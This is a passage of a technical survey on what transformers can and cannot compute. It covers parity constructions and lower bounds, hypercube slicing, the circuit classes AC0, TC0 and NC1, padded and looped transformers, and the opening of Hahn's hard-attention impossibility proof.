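# What Transformers Can and Cannot Represent: Constructions, Impossibility Results and the Gaps Between Them

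## What constructions and impossibility results establish

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of symbols and computes a vector of numbers for each position. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the design in 2017, and nearly all large language models now use it. Theorists study its expressivity, meaning which functions a transformer can compute for some choice of its weights, and how many layers, neurons or bits of precision it needs. A construction gives a network that computes a function, while an impossibility result proves that no network of a given type can compute it. Many tasks have results of both kinds, but there is often a wide gap between the networks that have been built and those that have been ruled out.

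### The transformer layer

Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, define the layer in the usual way. Position i starts with a vector xᵢ of d numbers, the sum of a vector for the symbol and a vector for its place in the sequence. Attention comes first. Each position multiplies its vector by three weight matrices to get a query qᵢ = Qxᵢ, a key kᵢ = Kxᵢ and a value vᵢ = Vxᵢ. Position i then scores every position j by

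sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d′,

where d′ is the length of the keys. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢₙ)).

Position i adds the weighted average of the values, multiplied by an output matrix O, to the vector it already had:

yᵢ = xᵢ + O(αᵢ₁v₁ + … + αᵢₙvₙ).

A layer can run several such attention heads side by side and add up their results. After attention, a small feedforward network works on each position separately, with the same weights everywhere:

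new xᵢ = yᵢ + B · ReLU(Ayᵢ + a) + b.

Here ReLU(z) = max(0, z) is applied to each number separately, and each result is the output of one neuron. Information moves between positions only during attention, so the feedforward network can compute only on information already at its position.

In an encoder, every position attends to the whole input. In a decoder, the type used in current language models, the scores for later positions are set to −∞, so each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Many proofs replace softmax with hard attention, which attends only to the highest-scoring position or positions. Real models also use layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors. Most definitions omit it, though it matters a good deal for some tasks.

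### "Some weights work" against "all weights fail"

Take a fixed class of networks, say all transformers with six layers and vectors of length 512, and a function f. A construction establishes a claim of this form:

*there are weights θ such that, for every input x, the network with weights θ outputs f(x).*

An impossibility result establishes the negation:

*for all weights θ there is an input x on which the network with weights θ does not output f(x).*

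For a given class of networks and a given function, either some network in the class computes the function or none does. A construction proves the first claim by giving one such network, which anyone can check. An impossibility result proves the second, and its argument has to cover infinitely many settings of the weights, including ones nobody would think of trying, so a long failure to find a construction is not a proof.

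A construction is a stronger result when it uses a weaker model, because larger networks can implement it too by leaving their extra neurons idle. An impossibility result, by contrast, is stronger when it covers a broader class of models, because it also applies to every smaller class within it.

An impossibility theorem may not apply to the networks people train, because they may fall outside the class it covers. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares the predictions of seven theories with the behaviour of trained models. Theories that assume hard attention rule out the majority function (whether more than half the bits are 1), because hard attention cannot count over the whole input. But small softmax transformers learned majority and handled inputs longer than those in training. The theorem about hard attention is correct, but it does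 not apply to softmax transformers. A method of construction does not set a limit on what transformers can do either. C-RASP is a small programming language whose programs compile into transformers, so each program is a construction. Transformers can still succeed at a task that has no short C-RASP program, and Altabaa and colleagues trained some that do.

Results also depend on whether one set of weights must handle inputs of every length or the weights may change with the length n. In *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2024) note that a few constructions let the weights, or even the dimension of the vectors, depend on n. They consider this a stronger assumption, because a different model would have to be trained for each maximum length.

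A bound is tight if the opposite bound matches it, and loose if the true answer is far from it. A separation is a task that one class of networks can do and another cannot within the same resources, so proving one requires a construction for the first class and an impossibility result for the second.

The term "lower bound" causes confusion because its meaning depends on which quantity is bounded. Strobl and colleagues bound the set of computable functions, so they use "lower bound" for what transformers can do and "upper bound" for what they cannot. Complexity theorists usually bound the resources needed to compute a function. In the title of *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), a lower bound is a minimum depth that a function requires, which limits what shallower networks can do. Kolaitis and Sengupta also use this second sense when they discuss how many intermediate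 tokens a transformer needs. The theorem "no network with fewer than 50 neurons computes f" is therefore a lower bound on size and an upper bound on expressivity.

### Parity, counted in neurons

The parity function returns 1 if an odd number of its n input bits are ones, and 0 otherwise. How many neurons does a feedforward ReLU network without attention need to compute it?

The most literal way to compute parity is a lookup table with one neuron for each n-bit string with odd parity. For a string a containing |a| ones, the neuron sums the input bits with weight +1 where a has a one and −1 where it has a zero, subtracts |a| − 1, and applies the ReLU. The result is 1 if the input equals a and 0 otherwise. The output is the sum of all the neurons. Half of the 2ⁿ strings are odd, so this takes 2ⁿ⁻¹ neurons. An appendix to *A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023) contains a version with twice as many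 neurons, one for each string of either parity.

Parity depends only on the sum s = x₁ + … + xₙ, however, and the table ignores this. One hidden layer can draw a zigzag, or sawtooth, as a function of s:

ReLU(s) − 2ReLU(s−1) + 2ReLU(s−2) − … ± 2ReLU(s−(n−1)).

The line climbs from 0 to 1 as s goes from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 at s = 2, climbs again, and so on. For four bits with three ones, the four neurons give 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the output is 3 − 4 + 2 − 0 = 1. In general, n bits take n neurons.

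A deeper network can compute parity with even fewer neurons. Let n be a power of two, say 64. The first layer replaces s with the smaller of s and 64 − s. Since 64 is even, this keeps the parity, and the result lies between 0 and 32. The next layers do the same with 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2, leaving 0 or 1, which is the parity of s. For example, a sum of 45 becomes 19, 13, 3, 3, 1 and 1. Each of these folds takes one layer of two neurons, because the smaller of s and 2h − s equals ReLU(s) − 2ReLU(s−h) for s between 0 and 2h. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the fold is the "tent map" of dynamical systems.

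| Construction | Hidden layers | Neurons | Neurons for n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 1 | 2ⁿ⁻¹ | 2⁶³, about 9.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Sawtooth of the sum | 1 | n | 64 |
| Repeated folding | log₂ n | 2 log₂ n | 12 |

All three networks are correct. The first is not evidence that the other two exist, and no result so far shows that 64 is the best a single layer can do.

A short argument nearly proves this for networks that read only the sum s. Suppose the hidden layer has m neurons, each computing ReLU(ws + b) for its own w and b. As a function of s, each neuron is a straight line with at most one bend, so the output is piecewise linear with at most m bends. To compute parity, the output must lie above some threshold when s is odd and below it when s is even. It must therefore rise somewhere between 0 and 1, fall somewhere between 1 and 2, and continue alternating through all n intervals.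 This takes n − 1 switches between rising and falling, and each requires at least one bend, so m is at least n − 1 for any choice of weights.

That leaves n against n − 1, and the construction turns out to have one neuron to spare. For four bits, the formula

6 − 2ReLU(s−1) + 2ReLU(2−s) − 3ReLU(10/3−s)

takes the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 at s = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, with three neurons. Each further bit costs one more neuron, which adds a bend at s = 4, then at 5, and so on. For every n from 4 upwards, n − 1 is therefore the exact answer for one-layer networks that read only the sum. (Two or three bits still need n.) The gap has closed.

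Published constructions have used more neurons than necessary. An appendix to *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) gives one with more than 3n/2 neurons, three for each even value of the sum. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) presents a construction with n + 1 neurons as folklore. *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds* (Peri, Febbe and Fanelli, 2026) proves that n neurons are enough, by placing one bend between each pair of neighbouring values of the sum and solving a system of linear equations for the output weights. None of these constructions was meant to be minimal, and a construction alone doesn't show how far it is from the minimum.

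*Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015) introduced the sawtooth argument to the theory of deep networks. It took 2ᵏ evenly spaced points on a line with alternating labels, fitted them exactly by composing the tent map with itself k times, and bounded how often a shallow network can cross the threshold between the two labels. Adding two piecewise linear functions at most adds their numbers of pieces, while composing them can multiply those numbers. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) proved a more general separation. For every k, there is a ReLU network with about 2k³ layers and 3k³ neurons that a network with at most k layers can approximate well only if it has more than about 2ᵏ neurons.

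The same counting argument gives a lower bound on the depth a network needs to compute parity. If each layer has two neurons, a layer can cut each existing straight piece into at most three, so L layers give at most 3ᴸ pieces. Parity of 64 bits needs 64 pieces, so it needs at least four layers, and folding uses six. The bound is off by a constant factor, which most papers on the subject would call tight.

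### When neurons may read more than the sum

The proof that n − 1 neurons are necessary depends heavily on the restriction to the sum. Without it, the results are much less clear-cut. The best-studied version of the question concerns threshold gates, which output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Flipping one bit always changes the parity, so a circuit that computes parity must give different outputs on any two inputs that differ in one bit. If every gate in the first layer gave the same output on both, so would every later layer. The first layer must therefore contain, for each such pair, a gate that gives different outputs on the two inputs.

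In geometric terms, the inputs are the corners of an n-dimensional cube, the pairs are its edges, and each gate is a flat slice through the cube. The problem is to find the fewest slices that cut every edge. Cutting once across each dimension takes n slices, and n are necessary if no gate has a negative weight. Fewer can be enough when negative weights are allowed, though *Slicing the hypercube is not easy* (Yehuda and Yehudayoff, 2021) calls it "tempting to guess" that n are necessary. Around 1971 Michael Paterson found five slices that cut every edge of the six-dimensional cube, which gives about 5n/6 for n dimensions. This remained the best known count for more than fifty years, until Soiffer, Itty and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Upper Bounds for Slicing the Hypercube*, found eight slices for the ten-dimensional cube with the help of search programs that a language model had written.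 Their result lowers the count to about 4n/5, or 52 slices instead of 54 for n = 64.

The best lower bound that Soiffer and colleagues cite shows only that the number must grow at least as fast as n^(13/19), up to a logarithmic factor. *Improved lower bound for hypercube edge slicing* (2025) records the conjecture that the true number is proportional to n. The gap between the upper and lower bounds therefore remains open even for the first layer of a circuit computing one of the simplest functions. The natural construction was not optimal, and it took half a century for anyone to improve on the construction that replaced it.

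### AC0, TC0 and NC1

Most impossibility results for transformers use circuits. A circuit takes n bits as input and passes them through logic gates, and a circuit family has one circuit for each n. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output, and its size is the number of gates. In the three classes that matter most here, size grows at most polynomially with n.

AC0 contains the problems that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve, where a gate may take any number of inputs. One such problem is checking that brackets balance when there is a fixed limit on how deeply they nest. TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 if at least half of their inputs are 1. Majority itself is the standard example of a function in TC0 but not in AC0. NC1 allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length, but each gate takes at most two inputs.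 One problem in NC1 is deciding whether a list of permutations of five objects, applied in order, returns every object to its starting position.

Parity is in TC0. If s is the number of 1s among the n input bits, n threshold gates can test whether s ≥ 1, s ≥ 2, and so on up to s ≥ n. Adding their outputs with alternating signs, starting with plus, gives 1 if s is odd and 0 if it is even. Parity is not in AC0, and the two-layer case shows why. Suppose a circuit computes parity as an OR of ANDs. If an AND left out some bit, flipping that bit would change the parity but leave the AND true. Each AND must therefore include all n bits, as *Separating Circuits* (2021) explains, so it accepts only one input. The circuit needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ ANDs, one for each input with odd parity. This lookup table is very wasteful for ReLU networks, but it is the best possible design for an OR of ANDs. Johan Håstad proved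 in 1986 that at any constant depth the size must still grow exponentially in a power of n.

AC0 is strictly contained in TC0, and TC0 is contained in NC1. NC1 is conjectured to be strictly larger than TC0, and many results about transformers depend on that conjecture. These classes serve mainly as upper bounds: transformers of constant depth with modest precision compute only functions in TC0. This does not show that a particular transformer, or any transformer of reasonable size, can compute every function in TC0.

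Theorists often settle for an upper bound or a conjecture because strong impossibility results for neural networks would settle old questions about circuits, which are expected to be hard. Two ReLU neurons can imitate a threshold gate, since ReLU(z) − ReLU(z−1) is 0 for whole numbers z ≤ 0 and 1 for whole numbers z ≥ 1. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* uses such a construction to prove that any threshold circuit of polynomial size can be converted into a ReLU network of polynomial width and twice the depth. A proof that some function needs more than constant depth in such networks would therefore also put that function outside TC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta list as open even whether TC0 contains every problem solvable in polynomial time.

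### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will reach them. Strobl and colleagues describe expressivity as a prerequisite for trainability, since training must fail if no suitable weights exist.

Parity is again the clearest case of a function that networks can represent but do not learn. Peri and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 or 16 ReLU neurons on the parity of up to 17 bits. The training data contained every possible input string, so the networks did not need to generalise. Networks with n neurons still did not learn n-bit parity, although their theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but networks with extra neurons did better.

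Shoshani and Shamir proved that gradient descent can fail to learn parity. They studied a one-hidden-layer network that starts from random weights and is trained with a little random noise added at each step. The size of each neuron's gradient depends on how strongly parity correlates with whether the neuron is switched on. For a neuron with random weights and no bias, the square of that correlation averages less than 6e^(−n/4) on n-bit inputs, which is below one in a million for 64 bits. The neurons therefore receive almost no signal, and the added noise moves the weights at random. Unless the number of steps is exponential in n, the network ends up essentially no better than guessing. The theorem covers one loss function and one training method, because a claim about learnability, unlike one about expressivity, always depends on a training procedure. As Shoshani and Shamir point out, an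 "algorithm" that simply outputs parity learns it at once, and ordinary gradient descent can learn any parity on certain contrived networks.

In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) study how much of parameter space is taken up by weights that compute a given function. An input is insensitive if flipping any single bit leaves the function's output unchanged. Majority has exponentially many insensitive inputs, and parity has none. They prove that the weights computing functions with very few insensitive inputs have zero volume in parameter space, so random initialization almost surely misses them. They call their account an initial step. The theorem concerns weights that must work at every input length, and training moves the weights away from their initial values, though in their experiments the preference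 for insensitive functions persisted after training.

When Altabaa and colleagues scored the seven theories, predictions that a task is hard held up much better than predictions that it is easy. Many "easy" predictions rest on handcrafted weights that training need not find, and others rest only on an upper bound too loose to exclude the task. Correct "hard" predictions can also be right for the wrong reason. According to several theories, transformers cannot express parity, and transformers do fail at it, but they fail even on their own training data, which points to trouble with optimisation rather than expressivity.

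### Growth in n and a single model

Most of these theorems describe how a resource requirement grows as the input length n goes to infinity, but a trained model has a fixed number of weights and a maximum input length. As Strobl and colleagues note, bounding the length makes every problem finite and collapses many of the classes into one. A lookup table of constant depth can then solve any problem, though its constant size would be astronomical.

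Constants also affect how long inputs must be before a theorem is informative. In the form given in *Separating Circuits*, Håstad's theorem implies that depth-three circuits for parity need size at least 2^(0.1·√n) once n is large enough. This bound is below two gates at n = 64 and reaches a million only at about n = 40,000. Similarly, with a million training steps, noise of variance 1 and as many neurons as bits, the conditions of Shoshani and Shamir's theorem first hold at roughly 2,200 bits, whereas the networks that Peri and colleagues trained were already failing at around ten.

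So a theorem about growth may imply nothing about the sizes people use, even when the effect it describes occurs at those sizes. Strobl and colleagues defend the study of unbounded inputs partly on these grounds. They note that maximum lengths keep rising and cite experiments in which transformers failed to learn parity on strings of 2 to 50 bits.

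## Constant-depth transformers and threshold circuits

Threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can simulate any transformer that has a fixed number of layers and stores only short numbers, so such transformers compute only functions in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved this for ordinary softmax attention in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, and later work has mostly extended their theorem or looked for its converse. The theorem covers inputs of any length n, a constant number of layers L, and a vector of at most c·log n bits at each position, for some constant c (logarithms are to base 2). This is enough to store a pointer to another position, but not a copy of the input.

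### Simulating one layer

Most of the circuit consists of lookup tables. A function of c·log n bits has only 2^(c·log n) = nᶜ possible inputs, so its table has polynomially many rows, unlike the table for parity, which was exponentially large because it read all n bits. A depth-three circuit implements the table with NOT gates on the inputs, one AND gate per row, and one OR gate per output bit. The proof doesn't depend on what the functions are, so it holds for any scoring rule and any feedforward network with short inputs and outputs.

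Attention is the only step that reads more than that, because each position adds up n numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal use the classical result that threshold circuits can add n whole numbers in constant depth. One way to prove it is to cut the binary digits of the numbers into blocks of log n columns. Within a block, each number contributes less than n, so the block's total is less than n². For every t up to n², one threshold gate can test whether the total is at least t, provided that each bit is fed in as many times as its column's place value within the block. These gates' outputs determine the total, which has at most 2·log n bits and so covers its own block and the next. The totals of the even-numbered blocks therefore don't overlap, and together they form one long number. The totals of the odd-numbered blocks form another. AND and OR gates can add these two numbers in constant depth,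 because a carry enters a column exactly when some lower column has two 1s and every column in between has at least one.

A transformer computes with floating-point numbers, each a short integer times a power of two. The exponent has at most c·log n bits, so it takes only polynomially many values. Multiplying all the numbers by one fixed power of two therefore turns them into integers with polynomially many digits. The circuit adds these integers exactly and then cuts the result back to c·log n bits.

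Let D be the depth of this adder. The circuit simulates a layer in five stages:

1. For every pair of positions i and j, a table gives the exponentiated attention score (depth 3).
2. For every i, an adder sums the n scores to get the normaliser Zᵢ (depth D).
3. For every pair, a table divides the score by Zᵢ and multiplies the vector at j by the result (depth 3).
4. For every i, an adder sums these n products, which gives the output of attention (depth D).
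5. For every i, a table applies the rest of the layer, including the feedforward network and any normalisation (depth 3).

Multiple heads run in parallel, so they add no depth. Each layer has depth 9 + 2D, and the tables that produce the initial vectors add another 3, so the circuit has depth 3 + (9 + 2D)L. This depth does not depend on n, and the number of gates is polynomial.

The polynomial is very large, though. With n = 1,024 and c = 2, each position holds 20 bits, so the table for a single score has 2⁴⁰ rows, about a trillion, and there are about a million pairs of positions to score. Vectors of 512 sixteen-bit numbers would need a c of about 800 at that length. The theorem places transformers in TC0 but gives little idea of how much of TC0 they can compute.

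Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that a Turing machine with only logarithmic memory can print the simulating circuit for each input length n, a condition called log-space uniformity. Without such a condition, a circuit family can solve problems that no algorithm solves, because the circuit for length n can have the answer to the n-th case of the halting problem built in. Uniformity lets theorists compare transformers with ordinary complexity classes. For instance, if TC0 is smaller than polynomial time, no log-precision transformer can solve systems of linear equations exactly at every length. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture as easy to run in parallel as the transformer would have similar limits.

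### Other kinds of attention and arithmetic

Some weaker transformers are in AC0. Hao, Angluin and Frank proved this in 2022 for unique hard attention, where each position attends to a single highest-scoring position. The result holds because picking one position requires no counting. Average hard attention, which divides its weight equally among tied positions, can count. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith placed it in nonuniform TC0 the same year.

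Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, showed that transformers with polynomially many bits of precision are still in TC0. Lookup tables would be too large at that precision, since a table that reads n bits has 2ⁿ rows, so Chiang's circuits do the arithmetic directly. They use the theorem that threshold circuits can multiply n numbers in constant depth, which yields division and, through a truncated series, the exponential function. Addition needs a new method, because the exponents can now be so large that writing a number out in full would take exponentially many digits. Chiang groups numbers with nearby exponents, adds each group exactly, and proves that only the two largest group totals can affect the rounded sum.

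Transformers with average hard attention stay in TC0 without rounding if their weights are rational and they have no layer normalisation. Every value is then a fraction, and each layer lengthens the fractions by at most a factor proportional to n, so their length stays polynomial in n after a constant number of layers. For softmax attention with exact real arithmetic, Chiang's result places in TC0 every transformer that separates "yes" from "no" by a margin of at least 2^(−nᵏ) for some constant k.

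These proofs assume that the model adds n numbers exactly and rounds once at the end. Real hardware often rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. At constant precision, the running total takes only a fixed number of values, so the sum behaves like a finite-state machine. Rounded addition also preserves order, meaning that if x is at least x′, then x + y is still at least x′ + y after rounding. No sequence of additions can therefore swap two totals, as a machine that tracks odd and even must do. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that machines with this order property have AC0 circuits, so transformers with constant precision are in AC0 and cannot compute parity on long inputs.

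| Attention | Precision | Contained in | Proved or listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique hard | Any rational numbers | AC0 | Hao, Angluin and Frank |
| Average hard or softmax | Constant | AC0 | Li and colleagues (softmax); Kolaitis and Sengupta (both) |
| Average hard | O(log n) bits | TC0 | Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith |
| Average hard, no layer normalisation | Exact rational numbers | TC0 | Chiang |
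| Softmax | O(log n) bits, one rounding per sum | TC0 | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Softmax | O(log n) bits, fixed-point, rounding at each addition | TC0 | Li and colleagues |
| Softmax | Polynomially many bits, one rounding per sum | TC0 | Chiang |
| Softmax, margin at least 2^(−nᵏ) | Exact real numbers | TC0 | Chiang |

Li and colleagues leave open whether TC0 still contains log-precision transformers when they round at each addition and use floating-point rather than fixed-point numbers.

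Real models have constant precision, so strictly speaking the AC0 row applies to them in the limit. Li and colleagues give an example of where this starts to matter. The 16-bit format BF16 has no number between 256 and 258, so a model that uses it cannot spread its attention evenly over 257 positions. LLaMA 2, which uses BF16, accepts up to 4,096 tokens.

### Why the converse was missing

These results are all upper bounds. In 2022, Merrill and Sabharwal left open whether transformers can compute every function in TC0. The obstacle to a matching construction is that a transformer can do only a limited amount of work. On n tokens, each head compares n² pairs of positions, while a TC0 circuit can have nᵏ gates for any fixed k. With 1,000 tokens, twelve layers of twelve heads compute 144 million scores, while a circuit with n³ gates has a billion gates, and the ratio of gates to scores grows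 with n.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved a partial converse. They built a transformer with 2d layers that evaluates any threshold circuit of depth d, provided that the circuit is written out in the input next to the data. Each gate and each wire has its own tokens. A wire token attends to the gate it comes from and copies that gate's value, and a gate token averages the values of its wires and compares the result with its threshold. Transformers can therefore execute every TC0 algorithm if the input includes the circuit. But the written-out circuit also gave the model extra positions to work in, and later constructions showed that the model needed these positions rather than the description of the circuit.

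Wider vectors can also provide the extra room. Li and colleagues showed that if vector length can grow polynomially with n, transformers compute exactly AC0 at constant precision and exactly TC0 at logarithmic precision, with no extra tokens. This is why Kolaitis and Sengupta call the two containments essentially tight. They do not say the same of unique hard attention, because there are AC0 functions that no transformer of that kind can compute.

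### Padding supplies positions for the gates

Padding means adding blank tokens, also called pause or filler tokens, to the end of the input. They carry no information, but the model can compute a vector at each of them in parallel. With nᵏ blank tokens, attention can compare n²ᵏ pairs.

London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, assign one blank token to each gate of a circuit and one to each wire. The position vectors encode the wiring, so the circuit need not appear in the input. Two transformer layers compute one circuit layer. In the first, each wire token copies the value of the gate or input bit it comes from. In the second, each gate token sums the values of its incoming wires, and the feedforward network applies the threshold. With vectors of length O(log n) and polynomially many blank tokens, these transformers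 compute exactly the functions in AC0 at constant precision and exactly those in TC0 at logarithmic precision. The weights and position vectors may change with n, but a log-space machine must be able to generate them.

The AC0 result depends on how the arithmetic handles overflow. London and Kanade assume that a sum that grows too large stays at the largest representable number. This is enough for an OR gate, which only has to distinguish zero from more than zero. If sums wrapped around instead, the model could count modulo some number, and AC0 would no longer contain it.

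Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, showed that for each function in highly uniform TC0, some transformer with average hard attention computes it using the same weights for all input lengths and no position vectors. Their proof uses a logical description of this class from 1990. A function is in the class exactly when a formula can define it using variables that stand for positions, the quantifiers "there is" and "for all", and a quantifier meaning "for most pairs of positions". For a formula with k variables and an input of length n, the transformer uses nᵏ blank tokens, one for each way of assigning positions to the variables.

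Take the formula "there is a position i and a position j such that i comes before j, position i holds an *a*, and position j holds a *b*". It has two variables, so 100 symbols need 10,000 blank tokens. The token for (i, j) = (7, 30) looks up symbols 7 and 30 and records whether the condition holds. To handle "there is a j", the token attends evenly to the 100 tokens with i = 7 and computes the fraction for which the condition holds. If that fraction is above 1/(2n), where n is the number of symbols, the condition holds for at least one j. The next layer does the same for i. "For all" needs a fraction above 1 − 1/(2n), and "for most pairs" needs more than half. Each level of nesting in the formula takes one layer, so a fixed formula needs a fixed depth. With three variables, the same 100 symbols would need a million blank tokens.

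### Precision and looping

Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, worked out which of these modelling choices matter once a transformer has polynomially many blank tokens. The number of bits at each position, which is the vector length times the bits per number, must grow at least as fast as log n for positions to be distinguishable. When it does, constant precision yields AC0 and logarithmic precision yields TC0, and even polynomial precision does not go beyond TC0. Softmax and average hard attention give the same classes when the weights may depend on n in a simple way.

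Precision can make up for width, but not the other way around. In the log-precision construction, a token can point to any position m by storing just two numbers, √(1/m) and √(1 − 1/m). These pairs are unit vectors, so the dot product of two pairs is largest when they point to the same position. At constant precision, a transformer of polynomial width can still compute only functions in AC0, because it cannot count arbitrarily high and so cannot evaluate a threshold gate.

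Only the activations (the numbers computed while the model runs) need the extra bits. The weights can stay at constant precision, although London and Kanade note that the feedforward network must still apply its thresholds exactly. The common practice of storing weights in few bits and computing in more therefore need not reduce expressivity.

Both bounds assume constant depth. A looped transformer instead runs the same block of layers a number of times that depends on n. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) showed that looped transformers with about (log n)ᵈ repetitions and polynomial padding recognize exactly the languages in TCᵈ, which is defined like TC0 except that circuits may have depth proportional to (log n)ᵈ. Svete and colleagues added the constant-precision case.

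| Depth of the padded transformer | Constant precision | Logarithmic or polynomial precision |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | AC0 | TC0 |
| About (log n)ᵈ repetitions of a block, d ≥ 1 | ACᵈ | TCᵈ |

In the proof for looped models, the transformer first uses about log n repetitions to work out, from its input, a description of the circuit it should run, and then evaluates one level of the circuit per repetition. On the order of log n repetitions are enough to decide whether a path connects two points of a graph, to evaluate logical formulas, and to recognise all regular languages (those that a machine with finitely many states can recognise). Svete and colleagues draw the practical conclusion that, beyond logarithmic precision, adding repetitions is a better way to use extra sequential computation than adding bits.

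### Padding adds power at bounded precision

Padded transformers can compute all of AC0 or TC0, but this alone does not show that unpadded ones cannot. London and Kanade proved that unpadded transformers cannot compute all of AC0 at constant precision, with vectors of length O(log n), if the weights for different input lengths may be unrelated. AC0 circuits of some fixed polynomial size can simulate all unpadded transformers of this kind, but by a circuit hierarchy theorem, some functions in AC0 need more gates.

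The result follows from a counting argument. An unpadded transformer for length n consists of weights and n position vectors, which take on the order of n·log n bits at constant precision, so there are at most 2^(O(n·log n)) such transformers. A function that depends only on the first 2·log n bits of the input is a lookup table with n² rows, so there are 2^(n²) such functions, all in AC0. For large n there are more tables than transformers, and choosing a table at each length that no unpadded transformer computes gives a function in AC0 that no unpadded family computes. A padded model can compute it by giving each row its own token.

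London and Kanade could not prove the same at logarithmic precision, which they attribute to the lack of strong lower bounds for threshold circuits. For unrelated weights, however, the counting argument still works. If each vector has O(log n) numbers of O(log n) bits, the description takes on the order of n·(log n)² bits, still far below n². Li and colleagues had already stated that, at any precision up to O(log n), transformers with logarithmic-length vectors are strictly weaker than transformers with polynomial-length vectors, and that the latter compute all of TC0 at logarithmic precision.

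The question is harder for uniform families, in which a simple rule generates the weights for every length. Counting proves that a hard table exists but gives no simple rule for finding it. At constant precision, London and Kanade separate padded from unpadded models of the same fixed depth, but only with a quasi-polynomial number of blank tokens, 2^((log n)ᶜ) for some constant c. With c = 2 and 1,024 input tokens, that is 2¹⁰⁰ blank tokens. At logarithmic precision, the question is still open for uniform families.

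Padding cannot replace depth at constant precision. London and Kanade use Håstad's theorem to show that, for any number of layers, padded transformers with some larger number of layers can compute more.

### An experiment with parity

London and Kanade also tested whether blank tokens help in training. They trained a GPT-2-style transformer, with two layers of four heads each, to output the parity of strings of 20 to 300 bits. They compared a decoder with no blank tokens, the same model without the mask so that every position sees the whole input, and a decoder with n blank tokens after the n input bits. Each result is an average over three random seeds.

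None of the models beat guessing at any length when trained only on the final answer. London and Kanade therefore added intermediate targets. In the model with blank tokens, the j-th blank token had to predict whether the input contained at least j ones. These targets are the n thresholds in the first layer of the standard circuit for parity. The unmasked model had the same targets at its input positions. The plain decoder could not use them because only its last position has access to all the bits, so each position instead had to predict the parity of the bits up to that point.

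On parity, the plain masked decoder's accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits. The unmasked model stayed nearly perfect up to 200 bits, and the masked decoder with blank tokens did even better.

This is evidence about learning, not expressivity. The unmasked model had no blank tokens either and still did well, so much of the benefit probably comes from having many positions that see the whole input. The plain decoder also trained on different targets, so the comparison changes two things at once. The experiment also does not test the proved separation, which concerns constant precision. London and Kanade chose parity and ordinary precision because heavily quantised models trained poorly and the alternative was unrealistically long inputs.

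Other experiments with blank tokens have had mixed results. London and Kanade cite one team that improved a model's scores on question answering and school mathematics by pretraining it to use up to 50 of them, and another that saw performance fall when it replaced written reasoning with dots. The theorems require a number of blank tokens that grows polynomially with input length, so they do not directly explain the improvement from a constant 50.

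### What remains inexact without padding

Svete and colleagues conjecture that unpadded models with on the order of log n bits per position cannot express all of uniform AC0 at constant precision or all of uniform TC0 at logarithmic precision. The conjecture could fail if circuits of one fixed polynomial size were enough for the whole of the relevant class.

A proof is difficult because the known lower bounds for threshold circuits are far too weak. A circuit that simulates attention between all pairs of positions needs at least on the order of n² wires. According to London and Kanade, the best known lower bounds for threshold circuits of depth d have the form n^(1 + c^(−d)) for some c > 1, which is barely more than n when d is large. Using such a bound against unpadded transformers would require an explicit TC0 function that provably needs more wires than the transformer's own circuit has.

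An exact answer is known for much smaller models, in which both the precision and the length of the vectors are constant. Svete and colleagues note that, without padding, these transformers recognise exactly the languages that logical formulas with two position variables and the order relation can define. It is unknown whether padding would help them.

It is also unclear how much padding a particular problem needs. The constructions use one token per gate or one per assignment of variables, and neither count has a matching lower bound. Parity needs only about n threshold gates, so the general limit on work does not explain why transformers struggle with it.

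## Counting symbols: parity and polynomial comparisons

Although parity is in TC0, it was the subject of the first proofs that self-attention has limits. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) showed that hard-attention transformers cannot recognise parity, and that the confidence of softmax transformers on it must fall as strings get longer. Later constructions compute parity with softmax attention, without error, at every length, but each either has this falling confidence or drops one of Hahn's assumptions.

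### Hahn's hard-attention proof

Hahn's first model has a fixed number of layers and heads and uses unique hard attention, with ties going to the earliest position. The scoring rule, position vectors and feedforward networks can be anything, with unlimited precision.

The score that a first-layer head gives to position j depends on the bit at j, so each position has a maximum score, reached by one of the two bit values. (The score also depends on the bit at the head's own position, which adds a second case.) If we take the position with the highest maximum score and set its bit to the value that reaches it, the head attends to that position no matter what the remaining bits are.

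Each of the n positions runs its own heads, so setting a separate bit for each head could use up the whole string. Hahn instead sets a small random fraction q of the bits to random values. A given candidate then receives its best value with probability q/2, and all of a head's top k candidates miss theirs with probability (1 − q/2)ᵏ. For q = 0.1 and k = 200, this is about 1 in 28,500. The Lovász local lemma, a tool for avoiding many unlikely events at once, then shows that some choice of bits works for every head. The lemma requires that no head share candidates with too many others, so Hahn first sets a few extra bits to ensure this.

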